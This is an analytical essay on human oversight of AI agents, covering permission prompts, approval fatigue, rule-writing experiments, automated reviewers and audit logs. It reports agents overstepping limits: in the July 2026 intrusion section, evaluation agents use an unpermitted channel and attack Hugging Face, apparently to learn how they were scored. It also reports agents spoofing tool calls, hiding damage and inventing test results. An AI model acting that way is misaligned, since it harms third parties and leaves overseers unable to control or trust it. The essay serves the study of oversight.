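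Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Respondents could select several answers. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were judging their own attention.

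This decline is called approval fatigue. People scrutinize requests less and less because there are so many. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work, read nothing and shipped the result once it passed a test.

People still divide their attention fairly sensibly. In the survey, 77% of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. But they have to judge by how a request looks, and the riskiest command may look routine, like a set-up script with harmful code inside it. Almost all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, yet 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified were leaks of secrets, which restoring a file cannot undo.

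Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a model makes some of these decisions, partly because of approval fatigue. The 93% figure is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it. Users who approve 930 of every 1,000 requests refuse 70, and if 10 of the 1,000 were harmful, the refusals could include all of the harmful requests or none of them.

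The same uncertainty affects products that learn from a user's past decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who repeatedly clicks "allow" may be tired or running late, and may not want the software to make that choice for them in future.

### Whether more prompts can make an agent less safe

If every prompt uses up some attention, an agent that asks about everything could leave its user too tired to notice the one request that matters. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this idea into a simulation. The reviewer in it catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews and then gets worse. On review number *n*, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

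*max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))*

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests catches every dangerous action in the first 25. The catch rate falls to 60% by the 45th request and is 20% from the 65th onward.

The table applies this formula to an invented day in which an agent takes 125 actions, 10 of them dangerous. It assumes that the software is fairly good at picking out risky actions and that the dangerous ones are spread evenly among the requests.

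| Actions the user is asked about | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching one | Dangerous actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 40 | 8 | 94% | 2.5 |
| 125 | 10 | 48% | 5.2 |

Asking about 10 actions leaves too many dangerous ones unreviewed, and asking about all 125 exhausts the reviewer. Turan's own simulation, which used 125 deliberately difficult examples, showed the same pattern. With a reviewer capacity of 25, asking about 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about all of them let 57% through. Both percentages are high because the model that scored the risks did poorly on these examples.

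No human reviewed anything in this study, and Turan states that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The result also depends heavily on the rate. In the table's example, asking about everything would be the safest policy if the reviewer's average stayed above about 75%. It is reasonable to believe that the curve bends somewhere for real people, since programmers describe experiencing this, but a company can't use Turan's figures to determine how many prompts are too many.

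### Permission rules written in advance

Letting users decide beforehand what an agent may do can reduce prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach on 113 US residents from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and errands. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond the tasks.

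One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest to the user. A third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | AI model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
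| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules cut the number of prompts, but the people who wrote them blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Loose rules were a small part of the reason, since only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead did so automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and when prompted they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions.

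Yan didn't establish why rule-writers approved more. Perhaps setting the rules themselves made them feel the risk was already under control. The sample could also explain some of the difference, because Yan recruited extra people for this group later, without random assignment.

Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. In the group that approved each action individually, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted this as a failure because nobody had asked for the call, but many users would be glad of it.

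The experiment also tested Turan's idea on a small scale with people. Those who faced 18 prompts blocked slightly more than those who faced 10, so there was no sign that the extra prompts did harm. But the session took about 11 minutes, far too short to reproduce the fatigue of a working day with a coding agent.

### Plans, staged changes and graphs

Another option is for the user to approve the agent's plan once, making one considered decision at the start instead of dozens of hurried ones. But a plan is only a prediction, and the agent may revise it when a step fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Someone who assumes this has little reason to check the later steps. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 48 participants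 preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the end result, though this preference doesn't show that they caught more mistakes.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which moves the user's decision to the end of the agent's work, when the effects are visible. The system keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and lists which files each command changed so that the agent can undo its own mistakes. It interrupts the user only when the agent tries to reach something sensitive. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, so the software left them for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions.

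This works better than asking people to guess what a command will do, and it makes many mistakes reversible. It can't undo a leak, so YoloFS still prompts the user before an agent reads a sensitive file. The user also has to judge the hardest cases, because a change that looks reasonable to the agent may well look reasonable to a tired programmer scanning a long list.

A clearer view of the project might help that programmer. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that shows a software project as a graph, with a box for each main function and arrows for the connections between them. A box blinks while the agent works on it and stays highlighted after a change. Sixteen developers completed three programming tasks with the same agent, half with the graph and half with only a chat window.

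The two groups understood the code they had commissioned about equally well, with median scores out of 16 of 6.0 with the graph and 5.5 without it. People with the graph earned more of their points for explaining how parts of the project fitted together, while people without it earned more for knowing where the code was. The graph group also kept a steadier pace across the three tasks and trusted the agent slightly less. With eight people in each group, most of these differences could be due to chance.

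All eight people who had the graph, a live map of what the agent was altering, admitted accepting some changes without really checking them, apparently because they could see the tests passing. Chou and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so the study can't show whether the graph would have helped people find one.

### Whether agents wear down the people who oversee them

Mitchell and colleagues think these problems will get worse with use and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that a person supervising an agent has to follow its reasoning, plan, choice of tools and results while also doing their own work. Nobody can study all of this as fast as it appears, so people fall back on quick judgements, such as trusting fluent explanations or code that passes its tests.

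Bainbridge argues that people who mostly monitor lose the skill to step in. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions, which didn't happen in the control rooms Bainbridge described. If a tired user approves a plan because it is confidently worded and easy to skim, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training could favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that are easy to check.

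They recommend that developers build in friction at important moments, for example by asking users what assumption an approval rests on or, as in cognitive forcing, having them record a view before they see the agent's. Developers should also group related changes for review and let software check whatever doesn't need human judgement. They also recommend that employers provide breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them do some work without AI, and drop productivity targets that reward quick approval. Reviewers should not be the people who benefit from the approval.

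Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. They reply to the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by noting that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but say that people tire of reading those too. They expect agents to fail sometimes even if alignment improves, because a system flexible enough to serve many users will sometimes misjudge what one of them wanted.

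The argument is strongest on attention, where practitioners' accounts and experiments on automation bias both support it. There is less evidence that overseeing agents damages people's abilities. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from people writing essays with chatbots, from other kinds of automation and from individual accounts of tedium. A programmer who checks less than she did a year ago may have lost skill, or she may have noticed that the agent makes fewer mistakes, which is the explanation one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave. The training loop is a reasonable prediction, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential risk and document no case of it.

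The remedies also slow users down. A programmer who wanted to save time with an agent told Salerno and colleagues that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". If an employer adds friction that staff dislike, some will look for the setting that turns it off, as the users in the 80 automatically approved reports did.

### The case for automated review

An automated reviewer can examine the five-hundredth action as closely as the first. In Yan's experiment, the model that screened actions for the second group flagged all seven unrequested actions, but the people who then reviewed them approved 46%. If the software had blocked everything the model flagged, none of the seven would have gone ahead. But the model also flagged three of the 11 actions that the day's tasks required, so the assistant would have completed about 73% of its work, compared with 97% when people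 made the final decision.

The test suited the model because Yan defined unrequested actions by comparing them with the written task, which the model also had. Nobody tried to deceive the model, and it judged each action only once. Yan mentions separate research in which automated permission systems missed some dangerous actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that user instructions are normally ambiguous. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the user considers off limits, and even a more capable reviewing model can't recover information the user never gave. They also point out that hostile text written to mislead the agent might mislead the reviewing model too. A rule that limits the agent to one folder avoids both problems because software can enforce it without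 interpreting anything.

Wang and colleagues also argue that industry has already chosen approval prompts. Of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent ran, and none used a model to check actions against the user's intentions. The absence of model-based checks is hard to reconcile with Claude Code's auto mode, which Yan describes as a form of model-based review. Wang and colleagues may have classified it differently, or the market may have changed since. The popularity of prompts doesn't prove that they are safer, since they are also cheap to build and make the user responsible for whatever happens next.

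Wang and colleagues would let models filter out actions that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous, and Mitchell and colleagues also include automated checks among their remedies. The two sides still disagree about uncertain cases. The evidence so far suggests that people shouldn't be the only safeguard in these cases, since they approved nearly half of the actions the model had correctly flagged. But if the model blocked every uncertain action, it would stop a good deal of useful work, and if it allowed them all, users wouldn't know there had been a decision to make.

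### The records of the July 2026 intrusion

Permission prompts can prevent an action, while logs are mostly useful afterwards. A case from July 2026 shows how far logs can help investigators. During an internal evaluation of cybersecurity skills, agents run by OpenAI attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible.

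The agents left extensive records. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel the evaluation didn't permit, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Investigators could also read what the agents had written about their aims. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

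That conclusion is an inference, because an agent's written reasoning isn't always a true account of what caused its actions. The transcripts had another weakness. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an independent review that found "tool-call spoofing" in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The term suggests that some text looked like a tool call when the agent hadn't used the tool. Investigators who relied on those transcripts alone could have recorded events that never happened, so they would need to compare the transcripts with records that the agents couldn't write to, such as those kept by the computers the agents contacted.

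The reports of damaged files show similar problems on a smaller scale, so an agent's own summary is a poor place to start an investigation. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how an agent responded to the harm it had done, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%.

The other obstacle is the number of messages and files. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to look through all 70,000, but the attack lasted three days. Only software could have read the messages in time to raise an alarm, and someone with the authority to stop the agents would still have had to respond.

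### Whether a log can show that someone oversaw an action

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that an ordinary log of an agent's actions doesn't contain enough information to answer several questions that a court or regulator would ask. One is whether a human was able to intervene, which depends on whether a particular person had the authority to stop the action at that moment and enough time to do so. A log that lists only actions, times and whether each action was permitted contains neither fact.

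An activity log might record that an agent deleted a folder at 14:02 and that the action was permitted. The user might have read the request and approved it, clicked "don't ask again" for deletions that morning, or switched off prompts a week earlier. If the "don't ask again" covered 300 later deletions, the log would contain 300 permitted actions that came from one human decision. To distinguish these cases, the log would have to record which option the user chose and when, what the prompt displayed, how long it stayed open, and whether the agent waited for an answer.

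Logs of individual agents can also miss what happens between them. In another of Janssen's examples, one agent reads confidential documents about a deal and a second sends messages to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted, but a list of separate actions doesn't show whether information passed from the first agent to the second.

Janssen's argument is about logic, and its practical importance is untested. A planned experiment would give three panels of experts the same cases. One panel would get a plain action log, one would also see where information came from, and one would get a record with legal categories added. Janssen accepts that if the first panel did as well as the third, the argument would be false or trivial in this setting.

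Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, propose a signed record that links each change in a software project to the agent sessions behind it. The record would name the model, the tools, an accountable owner and any human reviewers. This would fill a gap in the usual project history, which shows what changed but not which agent session produced it. Software could block the release of any change without a record. Kainan and Hershman do not report on the design's use.

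Like any valid signature, one made under this proposal shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that it doesn't show the contents are true or complete. The proposal requires the owner's name but not the reviewers' names, and in its worked example the owner and the reviewer are the same person. An organisation that wanted independent review would have to add that requirement itself.

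Access to records matters as much as their contents. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents secure access to the records of an incident and an independent review of it. A worker who has a pause button but can't see what the agent is doing is in what Elish called a moral crumple zone. The worker could be blamed for a failure because the log would show that they could have pressed the button.

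Even with full access, an investigator would learn more about whether people had the chance to oversee the agent than about how well they did it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for patterns, such as approvals that get faster while the agent's work gets more complicated, or a refusal rate that falls over a long session. These are useful warning signs, but time stamps can't show how carefully someone checked. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff.

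Their more direct proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's work, as in the test for hiring software. A coding agent could, for example, show a simulated request to delete a folder unrelated to the task, set up so that approving it does no damage. If a programmer approved 9 of 20 such requests, the employer would know that something was wrong with the prompts, the workload or the training, whatever else the log contained. The employer should respond with a break or a better prompt before a reprimand, because programmers who expect punishment have a reason to look for the planted requests and approve the others without checking them.
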